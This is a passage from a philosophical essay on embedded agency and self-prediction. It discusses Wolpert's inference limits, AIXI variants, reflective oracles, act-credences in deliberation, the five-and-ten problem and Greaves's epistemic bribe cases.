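He also gives a version that looks like an ordinary prediction. Consider a deterministic, classical universe containing a computer whose screen shows "yes" or "no" today. The laws of physics determine which states the universe could be in tomorrow if the screen shows "yes" today. The computer has to answer whether tomorrow's state will be outside that set. If the screen shows "yes", the state will be inside the set, and if it shows "no", the state will be outside. The computer is wrong either way, even if its programmer typed the correct answer into the program. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to think that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error. The argument does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the power of the computer. According to *Constraints on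 physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), a later treatment of the same devices, such limits would hold even for agents that could send signals faster than light.

These limits are less severe than they sound. Wolpert also proves that some device can infer any given quantity, including the width of the ditch. But no single device can be guaranteed to be right about everything, including itself. These results limit only guarantees of correctness, so they don't rule out an agent that gives credence 1/2 to each answer and doesn't claim to know which is correct.

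Another of Wolpert's theorems matters more for agents that live among other agents. No two devices can infer each other if each can be set up in any way regardless of how the other is set up. If they could, we could set up the first so that its answer was guaranteed to match the second's, and the second so that its answer was guaranteed to be the opposite of the first's, which is impossible.

### A world that does the opposite

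Demski and Garrabrant imagine a mapmaker who has to draw the route of a road still under construction. The construction team will see her map and deliberately build the road along a different route, so any map she draws will be inaccurate, however much she knows about roads.

The same thing can happen to a Bayesian predicting a sequence of bits. Suppose the predictor believes the bits are flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. After n bits, k of them 1s, Bayes' rule gives it a credence of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 1. The predictor guesses whichever bit it thinks more probable, or 0 if there is a tie. The environment does the same calculation and produces the other bit.

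| Bits so far | Credence that the next bit is 1 | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 3/5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 0 1 | 4/7 | 1 | 0 |

Every guess is wrong, although a child could see the pattern. But a predictor that saw the pattern would have faced a different sequence. If it had noticed the alternation after six bits and guessed 1, the seventh bit would have been 0. No deterministic predictor can escape an environment that is able to compute its guesses. (The credences do better than the guesses. They approach 1/2, as the prices for the market version of C did.)

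This way of defeating a predictor is called diagonalisation. If a program can compute the predictor's guesses, a slightly longer program can compute the sequence that defeats the predictor. So any predictor that eventually gets every computable sequence right must be uncomputable.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes the same problem between two agents. In the game of Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads or tails, and the first player wins if the choices match, while the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. If the first is going to play heads and the second can predict this, the second will play tails. But if the first can predict that, it will play tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it was going to play heads. The programs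 can't predict each other by simulation either, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever finish.

More computing power doesn't solve the problem. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that can tell whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. A player with one could predict an ordinary program, but its opponent would have one too, and so would no longer be an ordinary program.

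### What Bayesian learning guarantees

The main guarantee for Bayesian learners limits how much worse they can predict than any one of their hypotheses. The probability a learner gives to a series of observations is the weighted average of the probabilities its hypotheses give. If a hypothesis *h* starts with weight *w*, the learner's probability for any series is therefore at least *w* times the probability *h* gives it. Suppose a scoring rule penalises each prediction by log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to what happened. The learner's total penalty can then exceed that of *h* by at most log₂(1/*w*). If *w* is 1/1000, that is about 10 points, however long the series.

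If *h* is the truth, this is enough for learning. If a learner's predictions kept differing from the true probabilities by some fixed amount, its excess penalty would grow without limit, so its predictions must approach the true probabilities in the long run. The proof requires that the learner gave the truth some positive weight at the start. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth, and machine learning researchers call it realizability.

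Without a grain of truth, the limit on the penalty still holds, but Demski and Garrabrant list several things that can go wrong. The learner's probabilities may be badly calibrated, it may misidentify what causes what, and its credences may oscillate forever. For example, suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads two-thirds of the time and that it lands heads one-third of the time, and gives them equal weight. The coin is actually fair. Every head doubles the odds of the first hypothesis, and every tail halves them. When there have been ten more heads than tails, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, and when there have been ten more tails than heads, they are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the second. If the tosses never stop, both happen infinitely often, so the learner will forever switch between being nearly certain of one false hypothesis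 and being nearly certain of the other.

The limit on the penalty has a further weakness for an embedded agent, because it compares the learner with *h* on the observations that actually occurred. In the table, the hypothesis that the bits alternate predicts every bit correctly. But if the predictor had given that hypothesis enough weight to follow it, the environment would have broken the pattern. Like the accuracy argument for coherence, the limit compares credences while holding the facts fixed.

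AIXI is the ideal agent that treats its world as Alexei treats his video game. Its hypotheses include every computable environment, so it has a grain of truth if the world outside it is computable. But AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. This doesn't matter if AIXI is outside the world, because it then needs hypotheses only about how the world responds to its actions, but it does if the world contains another AIXI or the agent tries to predict its own behaviour. In those cases, its predictions will still be worse than any computable predictor's by at most a bounded amount. However, according to Demski and Garrabrant, the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume that the true environment is one of its hypotheses.

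Adding more powerful hypotheses to AIXI's list doesn't help. By the same diagonal argument, an agent that could learn every environment at the new level would have to be more powerful than those environments, so it would still be missing from its own list.

### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

*Embedded Agency* uses AIXI mainly for contrast. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, ask what would go wrong if AIXI treated its own actions as part of what it had to explain. In their variant, joint AIXI, each hypothesis is about a single sequence in which actions and percepts alternate. Like AIXI, the agent favours simple hypotheses and seeks reward, but it updates on its own actions as well as its percepts.

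When a joint AIXI agent presses a button, the hypotheses that predicted the press gain weight. The agent's own action is therefore evidence about what kind of world it is in, and can affect what it expects to see next. In ordinary AIXI, pressing the button does not by itself change the weight of any hypothesis.

Wyeth and Hutter test this in what they call the simplest possible environment, where each percept copies the action before it. If the agent chooses 1, it sees a 1, which is also its reward, and if it chooses 0, it sees a 0. Ordinary AIXI learns this because one of its hypotheses is that percepts copy actions, and that hypothesis never loses weight. But for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's underlying distribution never converges. Its credence that the next percept will match the action drops below some fixed value less than 1 infinitely many times, and the probability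 it gives to the whole series of percepts shrinks to zero.

The universal distribution that Wyeth and Hutter use allows for programs that stop producing output, so its credences in the next bit being 0 and being 1 can add up to less than 1. They prove that if these credences are rescaled to add up to 1, the agent learns any deterministic environment that has a computable rule, whatever actions it takes. In the copying environment, the wrong bit's share of the credence therefore shrinks to zero, so the missing credence must have gone to the possibility that the sequence ends rather than to the wrong bit. Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely that rescaling also works for environments that involve chance, but this is an open problem.

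The negative result also depends on how the actions are chosen. Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so its actions come from a process that its hypotheses do not cover. Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee about those actions, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. The sequence that causes the failure has to be uncomputable. An agent in the copying environment that always chose 1 would collect every reward, but it would be following a computable sequence, so the theorem would not apply to it. The theorem shows that the usual guarantee fails for an agent that models itself in this way, but Wyeth and Hutter say that joint AIXI might never choose a sequence that defeats its own learning, and they do not know whether it behaves well in reasonable environments.

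### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues found a way for an agent to be among its own hypotheses. They start with programs that can flip coins and consult an oracle. The oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than *p*?", where M may consult the same oracle. The oracle is reflective if it satisfies two conditions:

1. if the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than *p*, the oracle always answers yes;
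2. if the probability is less than *p*, it always answers no.

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

Now let M be a program that queries the oracle on whether M will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2. M outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*.

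- If 1 − *q* is greater than 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes. Then *q* is 1 and M never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − *q* is less than 1/2, the oracle must always answer no. Then *q* is 0 and M always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.

The only consistent possibility is that *q* is 1/2. The oracle in effect flips a fair coin, and M outputs 1 half the time.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies the two conditions for all such programs at once. Their proof uses the same infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem that Christiano and his coauthors used for credences about credences. But here a credence of 1/2 is exactly right, because the program M outputs 1 half the time. A credence of 1/2 in C is wrong by 1/2 either way, because C is either true or false. The paradox disappears because M's output is random where a definite prediction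 would make itself false.

An agent can use such an oracle to make decisions. Suppose it has two options, 0 and 1, with expected utilities between 0 and 1. It considers a program that outputs 1 with probability 1/2 plus half the amount by which option 1 is better than option 0. If option 1 is worth 0.8 and option 0 is worth 0.4, this probability is 0.7. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is greater than 1/2, the oracle answers yes, and the agent takes option 1. If the options are equally good, the oracle may give either answer. The agent never has to simulate the other agents in its world, so it avoids the infinite loop, and those agents can be ordinary parts of the world that use the same oracle.

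Fallenstein and colleagues show that when several agents of this kind play a game, they play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads with probability 1/2. The oracle answers each call independently, so a player that asks the same question as its opponent gets the result of a separate coin flip and can't use that answer to copy or avoid the opponent's choice.

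Games can have many equilibria, though, and for each one there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it. For example, two drivers may have to choose which side of the road to use. Depending on the oracle, either both expect the other to keep left or both expect the other to keep right, and in each case they are correct. The two conditions on the oracle do not favour either expectation.

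A reflective oracle is more powerful than any ordinary program, but an agent that has one is no more powerful than the worlds it considers. Wyeth and Hutter report that Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein later found a reflective oracle that is computable in the limit. That means a program can produce approximations that eventually converge to the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell from the program how close it has come. Wyeth and Hutter consider the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, but say its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation.

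### One prior over universes that include the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. Each of its embedded Bayesian agents has a single prior over universes, which it updates on its own actions as well as its observations. A universe includes both the agent and its environment, and specifies how each behaves and learns.

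An agent can derive both a model of itself and a model of its environment from that single distribution by ordinary conditioning. The self-model is its credence in each possible next action given the history, and the environment model is its credence in each possible next percept given the history and that action.

Suppose two copies of an AI agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The first copy gives credence 0.4 to universes where both cooperate, 0.4 to those where both defect, and 0.1 to each of the two mixed cases. According to its self-model, it will cooperate with probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. According to its environment model, the other copy will cooperate with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 if the first cooperates and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if the first defects.

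The expected score is then 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for cooperating and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 for defecting, so the agent cooperates. This follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, and the agent's choice does not cause its twin's, so the agent should use the same probability of 0.5 for both options. That gives 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting.

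Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities if its prior gives positive weight to the true universe, a condition called a grain of truth. The result holds even if the future differs from the past, as it will if the other agents are still learning. They also prove that such agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about itself. Finally, they use reflective oracles to construct a prior that gives positive weight to every computable universe and to the universes the agents inhabit, so they no longer have to assume a grain of truth.

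Convergence applies only to predictions about what actually happens. If Ruth always walks to the bridge, her predictions about her walks can become perfect while her credence that she would clear the ditch if she jumped stays badly wrong. Walking to the bridge can still be the best policy given her beliefs.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that a simplicity-weighted prior always includes a correlation between an agent's behaviour and its environment, because a universe containing two similar agents has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated agents. An agent with this prior may therefore treat its own choice as evidence about others before it has observed any of them. They see this as a consequence of Occam's razor, which is a respectable epistemic principle, but anyone who holds the settlement claim needs to explain how a preference for short descriptions follows from evidence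 and accuracy.

These results show that a Bayesian can learn about a world that contains it without contradiction, but not that any real agent can do so. Emmy has no reflective oracle, and her time and memory are limited. If someone with a faster computer can work out her guesses, she may be in the position of the predictor in the table, unless she can flip a coin that the other person can't see. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their theory could serve as an idealised model of current AI agents built on foundation models, which also use one model to predict both actions and percepts. But the convergence theorems also need a grain of truth, which joint prediction alone does not supply. An agent without a grain of truth can still be sure of doing almost as well as the best hypothesis it has thought of, on the observations it actually gets.

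## Can an agent assign probabilities to the options it is choosing between?

Meulemans and colleagues describe embedded agents that have a credence in each action they might take next. Some philosophers think that nobody can have such credences while deciding what to do. Ruth, standing at the edge of the ditch, can predict whether she will jump or decide whether to jump, but on this view she can't do both at once. The philosopher Isaac Levi summed this up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". If he is right, the coverage claim fails even without self-referential sentences, because whenever Ruth makes a choice, there are propositions she can consider but can't give a credence to.

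An act-credence is a deliberating agent's credence about which of her present options she will take. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz distinguishes two theses about act-credences. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent never gives an option a credence of exactly 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that she gives it no credence at all. Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong thesis in 1977, as Levi did later. Most of its defenders apply it only to the choice at hand. Levi, for example, allows an agent to predict how she will choose tomorrow, just as she might predict a stranger's choice.

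The strong thesis also rules out some credences about other things. Suppose Ruth thinks that her boots will get wet with probability 0.2 if she jumps, and that they will certainly stay dry if she walks to the bridge. If her credence that they will get wet is 0.1, her credence that she will jump must be 0.5, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. So if she can't have a credence about jumping, she can't have one about wet boots either. Rabinowicz notes that this is true of every event whose probability depends on what she chooses.

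### Bets on one's own choice

One argument for the strong thesis starts from the same link between credence and price as the Dutch book argument. An agent's betting rate is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet, divided by the payout. This rate should stay the same if the bet is somewhat larger or smaller. Spohn argued that an agent has no betting rates for her own options.

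Suppose Ruth is choosing between option A, which is worth 10 to her, and option B, which is worth 9. She expects to choose A. Then someone offers her a bet that pays 5 if she chooses B. If she buys it for a price *c* and chooses B, she ends up with 9 + 5 − *c*, or 14 − *c*. This is more than 10 whenever *c* is below 4, so she will pay any price below 4 and then choose B. Read as a credence, a price of 4 for a payout of 5 would mean that she is 80 per cent confident of choosing B, although she expected to choose A until the offer came. The apparent credence also changes with the size of the bet:

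| Payout if she chooses B | Price below which she will buy | Price divided by payout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.99 |

In every row, the price is the payout minus 1, where 1 is the amount by which Ruth prefers A to B, so the price measures her incentives and not her confidence.

Rabinowicz points out that this argument works only if Ruth is certain that she will choose B once she has bought the bet, since otherwise she might refuse to pay 3.99 for it. But an agent who is certain that she will act rationally, and who can work out which act is rational, is certain of what she will do, which violates the weak thesis. He therefore reconstructs the argument so that it requires only that the offer makes B more probable. Ruth thinks B is unlikely until she receives the offer, which makes her think it likely. A betting rate is supposed to be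 a standing disposition to take bets when offered, so it can't equal a credence that the offer changes.

The reconstructed argument seems to prove too much, because it would also rule out credences about one's future acts, which even Levi allows. If someone offers Ruth a bet today on whether she will jump a ditch tomorrow, she will have a new reason to jump. Rabinowicz considers avoiding this problem by supposing that she will forget the bet as soon as she makes it, although it remains in force. Her price would then reflect only how likely she thinks the jump is. This does not help with a choice she is making now, because she has no time to forget the bet.

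Rabinowicz therefore accepts that Ruth has no betting rates for her present options. He concludes that credence and betting are less tightly connected than Spohn and Levi assume. Credence is strength of belief, and a bet is one way of measuring it, which fails when the bet disturbs what it is meant to measure. (If a hot thermometer warms a drop of water, nobody concludes that the drop had no temperature.)

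Rabinowicz also describes a betting arrangement that would not affect Ruth's choice between A and B. She agrees to trade a bet on B at a fixed price without knowing whether she will have to buy it or sell it. Suppose the bet pays 5 and her credence in B is 0.2. At a price of 1, buying and selling both have an expected value of 0, so she can accept. At a price of 2, buying has an expected value of −1, and at a price of 0.5, selling has an expected value of −0.5. If she judges the arrangement by its worse side, she will accept only a price of 1, which matches her credence. Since she has no idea which side she will be on, the bet gives her no motive to choose either option. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty is rare, and the rule of judging by the worse side is controversial. But the example shows that act-credences could have some connection with betting.

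Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that much of this dispute is about the word "credence". In Frank Ramsey's theory, a credence is a disposition to choose some gambles over others. Liu and Price compare the agent's choices to a bank of switches, each of which accepts or declines a gamble. The pattern of settings reveals her credences about everything the gambles depend on. But if a new gamble depends on how one of the switches is set, it only adds a reward for setting that switch one way, and her response doesn't reveal how she expected to set it. Ramsey's theory therefore excludes credences about the acts she is choosing between, as does Savage's.

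It is easy to build a theory in which an agent has act-credences, meaning probabilities for the options he is choosing between. Liu and Price imagine an agent with a digital assistant that predicts his behaviour from his purchases and dinner reservations. If we count the assistant's probabilities as his own wherever he has none, he has act-credences. Whether he and the assistant together count as an "agent" is a question of terminology.

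### Do act-credences have any use?

Spohn's other argument, which doesn't rely on bets, is that a decision maker chooses the act she likes most, however probable it is, so there is no point in assigning her a credence about whether she will perform it. Spohn told Rabinowicz that he thinks the strong thesis is intuitively plausible for this reason.

The arithmetic supports him, at least when an act's expected utility is calculated on the supposition that the agent performs it. Ruth's original credences, 0.4 that she would jump and land and 0.1 that she would jump and fall, gave jumping an expected utility of 4. Now suppose she becomes much less likely to jump, so that the two credences are 0.08 and 0.02. Her credence in landing given that she jumps is 0.08/0.1, which is 0.8 as before, and the expected utility is still 4. In general, for an act A with possible outcomes *o*,

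expected utility of A = Σ [P(A and *o*) / P(A)] × utility of A and *o*.

If P(A) changes while the conditional credences stay the same, the top and bottom of each fraction change by the same factor, so P(A) makes no difference unless it is 0, in which case every fraction is 0/0.

James Joyce, a decision theorist who thinks that agents do have act-credences, agrees in a 2002 reply to Levi that it is always a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi grants that act-credences are not incoherent in themselves, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned".

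But a credence can exist even if it is useless. If Ruth knew this morning that she nearly always takes the bridge, she still knows it at the ditch. Rabinowicz asks why starting to deliberate should make her give up a credence that does no harm. He adds that act-credences may help her decide how to deliberate, since she needn't spend much time on an option that looks unattractive and that she is unlikely to take.

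Act-credences can also affect what an agent should do. In the case known as Death in Damascus, a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and he will die if he meets Death there. Death has already gone to the city where he predicted the man would go, and his predictions are right 90 per cent of the time. If the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo is 0.8, his credence that Death is there is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Causal decision theory holds Death's location fixed and evaluates each journey by its effects, so it recommends Damascus. But if the man's credence that he will go to Damascus rises to 0.8, his credence that Death is there becomes 0.74, and the theory recommends Aleppo. Rabinowicz cites the case to show that act-credences can explain why some deliberation is unstable. Spohn's argument therefore holds only if the agent conditions on each act, as evidential decision theory requires,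 or if her acts are not evidence about the state of the world.

Joyce thinks that act-credences help explain how a decision produces an act, although they do not justify the act. Ruth sees jumping as under her control only if she is certain that deciding to jump will lead to jumping. Joyce infers that she must have credences about her decisions and hence about her acts. Liu and Price reply that this inference depends on defining conditional credences as ratios. Ramsey thought that one can have a credence in *q* given *p* without a definite credence in *p*. If he was right, Ruth can be certain that deciding to jump would lead to jumping without having any credence about what she will decide.

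### Does deliberation cancel the evidence?

The strong thesis implies that credences disappear when deliberation starts and come back when it ends. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues that such gaps would undermine much of Bayesian theory, including the ratio formula for conditional probability and the rule for learning from evidence. In one example, during the afternoon a diner has credence 1/2 that he will choose red wine at dinner. At seven he starts to consider the question, and on Levi's view his credence vanishes, although he has learned nothing that would change it under Bayes' rule. Hájek also finds it odd to allow onlookers credences about what someone will choose but deny them to the person choosing, who usually has better evidence because he knows his own inclinations.

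Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness* (2019), reply that gaps of this kind are common. Suppose a detective, Marple, is 75 per cent confident that the butler did it. She then finds new evidence and spends the afternoon working out what it means. During that afternoon, it would be misleading to say that her credence is 75 per cent, and she has not yet reached a new one. Anyone who takes time to think will have such gaps.

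The comparison is only partly successful, because Marple has new evidence to process and the diner doesn't. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and offer a deeper explanation, which they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks Ruth whether she believes it is raining, she looks at the weather rather than examining her mind. In the same way, if someone asks whether she is going to jump, she considers whether to jump. Moran calls this feature of first-person questions "transparency". Liu and Price illustrate it with a guest who keeps wrongly predicting what he will order for breakfast. One morning the landlady asks him whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order it. While he is deciding, the second question amounts to a repeat of the first.

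This describes well how people normally answer such questions, but it does not show that the guest has lost his evidence about his breakfasts. If he has ordered toast on two days out of ten, he can remember this while he decides, and he might sensibly expect to decide against toast again. Liu and Price accept that an agent can keep a record of an earlier credence and that someone may still call it a credence. They insist only that it no longer has its usual authority, because the agent's deliberation now settles what he will do.

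Joyce starts from the opposing view but reaches a similar position. In a 2007 paper he argues that a free agent, while deliberating, can legitimately ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price call this the more fundamental principle and think that Joyce and Levi differ mainly in vocabulary. Joyce describes what Ramsey and Levi call an intention as involving a belief about what one will do, which grows stronger as deliberation proceeds and helps to make itself true. All of them agree that the agent does not arrive at this intention or belief by weighing her track record.

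The choice of vocabulary affects which part of the epistemic view is challenged. On Levi's account, Ruth has no credence about whether she will jump, so the coverage claim is false. On Joyce's account, she has one, so the coverage claim stands, but the evidence she had before she started deliberating does not determine that credence, which challenges the settlement claim.

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, takes the intermediate view that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. She borrows a case from Berislav Marušić in which someone who has kept about 30 per cent of her exercise resolutions considers training for a marathon. In a variant, she has a perfect record, but whether she can run depends on a lottery that she has a 30 per cent chance of winning. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. Vavova thinks the runner would be wrong to treat the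 cases alike, because keeping a resolution, unlike winning a lottery, is up to her. But she shouldn't ignore her record either. A longtime smoker who forgets how often people fail to quit may try to quit alone at a stressful time, which makes failure more likely.

Vavova suggests two ways to make this precise. The runner might be more than 30 per cent confident of success, or she might hold the 30 per cent estimate less firmly than she would in the lottery case. The second suggestion is modest, since a record of past resolutions is often weaker evidence than the rules of a lottery. The first is harder to defend, because all the resolutions in her record were also up to her, and she kept only 30 per cent of them. To be more confident this time, she needs to know of something that has changed, such as a training partner or a better plan.

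### Does certainty leave anything to decide?

Levi's further argument combines betting with the idea that certainty removes options. Suppose Ruth prefers A to B, and someone offers her a bet that pays 5 if she chooses A. She can pay any price up to 5 without losing anything, because she can then choose A and collect the 5. If her betting rate is her credence, she is certain that she will choose A. Levi then adds the weak thesis, which says that if she is certain she will not choose B, B is no longer one of her options. Her only remaining option is the best one. Principles of rational choice would then never rule anything out, because every option an agent had would already be rational. To avoid this result, Levi denies that Ruth has act-credences.

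Rabinowicz objects to the first half of the argument. Someone can be willing to take the bet and choose A without being willing to take the bet on its own. For example, a driver behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but if she doubts that she will swerve, she had better not accelerate. Levi answers that such doubt cannot arise in his case, because taking the bet and choosing A is a single option under Ruth's control.

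That answer seems right about what Ruth can safely do, but it also explains why the price doesn't measure her confidence. She will pay the full 5 because she can make sure she wins. The same method gave her a rate of 0.8 for B, so if both rates were credences, they would add up to 1.8. Levi says his argument was always conditional on equating credence with the betting rate, and that any betting rate she has while deliberating would not reveal a degree of belief. He and Rabinowicz nearly agree on this point.

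The weak thesis does not depend on bets. Levi's version distinguishes giving an outcome probability 0 from ruling it out. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability is 0 that the proportion of heads will fail to approach one half, but this is possible. Levi allows an option to have probability 0 in this sense. He objects only if an agent rules it out completely and still treats it as an option.

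*Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper by Hieronymi (2026), argues that even complete certainty leaves an agent with something to decide. She distinguishes being certain of an outcome from believing that one's efforts cannot affect it. Someone may have a genetic condition with a 30 per cent chance of becoming a terminal illness, whatever he does. He is uncertain about the outcome but has no decision to make about it. Conversely, someone may be certain that he will marry his partner because he is certain that he will decide to. The wedding still depends on his decision, so it would be unreasonable for him to just wait for it to happen.

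The natural objection is that he is certain only because he has already decided. Hieronymi answers with a case in which the certainty comes from testimony. A person is considering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend, who knows her well, is sure that she will, and she trusts her friend's judgment completely. But she has not decided, because she does not yet see the reasons as her friend predicts she will. As she gradually comes to see them that way, her confidence in the prediction need not weaken. If anything, she will be more impressed by how well her friend knows her.

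The adoption case shows at least that a high act-credence does not prevent a decision, though one might doubt whether a person who still has a momentous decision to make is ever fully certain of the result, rather than very confident. Hieronymi contrasts this case with that of Professor Procrastinate, who has good reason to write a review and predicts that he won't. She attributes his trouble to the mismatch between what he predicts he will do and what he would have himself do. Philosophers have often blamed it on mixing prediction with decision, but she notes that the person considering adoption also predicts her own decision and nothing goes wrong.

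### The five-and-ten problem

A different difficulty arises when the agent has to evaluate an option it is certain not to take. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an example called the five-and-ten problem, in which a computer program can take a $5 note or a $10 note and is designed to get as much money as possible. The program has its own source code and a description of how its environment works. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

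One would expect it to take the $10. But in the logic it uses, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. If the program in fact takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is therefore true. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". The program can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof that the search will find.
2. Then the program will take the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
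3. It will get $5, so the first half of S is true. It will not take the $10, so the second half is true too.
4. So if S has such a proof, S is true.

By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. Given enough time to search, the program therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

Nothing in the proof is false. The program takes the $5, so S is true. But the program uses S to predict what would happen if it took the $10, and S is no guide to that.

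An agent with credences can go wrong in a similar way. If it is certain that it will take the $5, its credence that it will take the $10 is 0, and the expected utility of taking the $10 is 0/0. Treating conditional credences as basic, as Ramsey did, allows the agent to have credences conditional on taking the $10, but coherence does little to constrain them. The agent could be sure that if it took the $10 note, the note would turn out to be a forgery. It would then take the $5 and never discover its mistake. Causal decision theory avoids dividing by zero because it evaluates taking the $10 by what doing so would cause. But if the agent is a deterministic program, this requires an account of what would happen if the program produced an output that its code rules out. The person considering adoption does not face this problem as long as she has a sensible view of what her life would be like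 if she decided against it.

A common remedy is forced exploration. The agent takes each option at random with some small probability, so no option has probability 0 and every conditional credence is well defined. But this means it sometimes takes the worse option on purpose. If it takes the $5 once in every hundred choices, it loses an average of 5 cents per choice. If one of the options is to step off a cliff, even a one-in-a-million chance of taking it may be too high.

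A less obvious problem is that an act may turn out differently when an agent does it at random than when it does it for a reason. Suppose Ruth always walks to the bridge, except that once in a hundred times a device in her boots makes her jump the ditch without warning. With no run-up, she clears it only 30 per cent of the time. Her credence that she will land if she jumps settles at 0.3, which gives jumping an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−20) = −11. The bridge is worth 2, so she keeps walking. If she had jumped deliberately, she would have cleared the ditch 80 per cent of the time, and jumping would have been worth 4. Her conditional credence is well defined and matches how often her past jumps have succeeded, but it still leads her to the wrong choice.

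The five-and-ten problem is a reason not to be certain of one's choice when evaluating options by conditioning on them, but it is no reason to avoid a credence of 0.3 or 0.99. The betting arguments, including the first half of Levi's, count only against measuring act-credences by bets. Spohn's argument from uselessness, where it holds, shows only that act-credences do not help to rank the options. None of these arguments shows that Ruth, while still deciding, can't be 70 per cent confident that she will jump. The arguments from transparency and evidential autonomy challenge the epistemic view more seriously, because they concern what could make 70 per cent the right figure when her own decision will settle the matter.

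## What should an agent believe when its belief changes the facts?

Ruth's chance of clearing the ditch rose with her confidence, and only a credence of 0.75 matched the chance it produced. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a case called Leap, in which every credence matches the chance it produces. Bob is trying to summon the courage to jump across a chasm. If he jumps with credence *x* that he will clear it, his chance of clearing it is *x*.

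Bob knows this rule, but it doesn't tell him what to believe, since every number from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. He might turn to accuracy for help. If we score only his credence that he will clear the chasm, his expected Brier penalty is

*x*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *x*)*x*² = *x*(1 − *x*).

The expected penalty is 0.25 when *x* is 0.5, 0.09 when *x* is 0.9, and 0 when *x* is 0 or 1. If Bob wants to minimize it, and counts the effects of his own belief, he should be certain either that he will succeed or that he will fail, which are equally good by this measure.

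### The imps' bribe

In a second case from Greaves, Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps and can plainly see a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a nearby summerhouse can read her mind. If Emily has credence *x* that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out to play with chance 1 − *x*/2. Emily knows all this, and her credence that any given one of them will come out matches that chance.

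| Credence that a child is in front of her | Chance that each of the ten comes out | Penalty for the first credence | Expected penalty for the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.475 | 1.285 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total is 1 + 3*x* − 1.5*x*², which keeps rising from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1. Emily's credences are therefore most accurate overall if she is certain that the child she is looking at isn't there. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe. Emily gives up one obvious truth for ten others, although she has no evidence against the first.

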